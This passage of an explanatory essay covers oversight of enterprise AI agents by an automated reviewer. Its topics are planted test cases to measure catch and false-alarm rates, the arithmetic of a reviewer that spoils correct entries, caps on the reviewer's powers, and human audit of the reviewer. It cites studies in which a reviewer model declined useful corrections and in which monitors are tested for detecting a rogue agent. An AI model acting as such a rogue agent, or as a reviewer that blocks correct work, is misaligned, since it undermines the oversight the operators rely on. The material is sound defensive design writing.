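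The best way to notice such changes is to plant bad grants among the real ones. With 200 planted cases, a company could measure a catch rate of 90% to within about four percentage points. At 1.5 cents per check, this costs $3, plus the work of inventing the cases, so the company could test every new version and even test daily, which would hardly be practical with a human reviewer. It should also measure false alarms, because a reviewer that flagged everything would catch every planted grant.

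False alarms matter even more when the reviewer can overrule an agent. Suppose the invoice agent enters 98% of invoices correctly, and a reviewer corrects 90% of its errors but spoils 2% of its correct entries. The error rate rises from 2% to about 2.2%, so the company would be better off without the reviewer. If the reviewer spoiled only 0.4% of the correct entries, the error rate would fall to about 0.6%.

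*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) studied this problem with two language models on invented tasks in two fields. Reviewers' rates of correcting and spoiling decisions varied substantially between models and fields. Giving the reviewers an explicit menu of actions eliminated harmful changes for only one of the two models, which then also declined to make useful ones. The paper concludes that a reviewer's competence and its power to overrule need to be tested together.

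The reviewer also has its own grants. To do its work, it may need to read every agent's log and suspend any agent's access, which would make its token more valuable to a thief than the invoice agent's. It doesn't need the right to give out access. Similarly, switching on the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex changes who answers a request but gives the agent no new permissions. A company could also limit the reviewer to, say, 20 suspensions an hour before a person has to take over. Suspending identical copies of an agent should count as one suspension, or the limit would stop the reviewer from suspending all of them when 200 failed together.

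Someone has to re-justify these powers. Another model doing this would need its own reviewer, but the chain can be short because each level has far fewer grants than the one below. A company with 10,000 grants might have a single automated reviewer with two or three grants. A person who could spare only eight seconds for each of the 10,000 grants could instead spend a whole day each quarter on the reviewer, reading a sample of its decisions and its results on planted cases.

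That person shouldn't be the one who set up the reviewer. AI developers have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they often build their agents' monitors from their own models. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test whether the monitors cover all internal uses, would detect a rogue agent and are themselves trustworthy. Few companies with an invoice agent could afford that, but an internal auditor could plant bad grants without telling the team that runs the reviewer.

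The reviewer's authority should also depend on its version. The old version can keep its authority until the new one passes the planted tests, as with a planned change to the invoice agent's model. The auditor would also read the real cases where the two versions disagreed.
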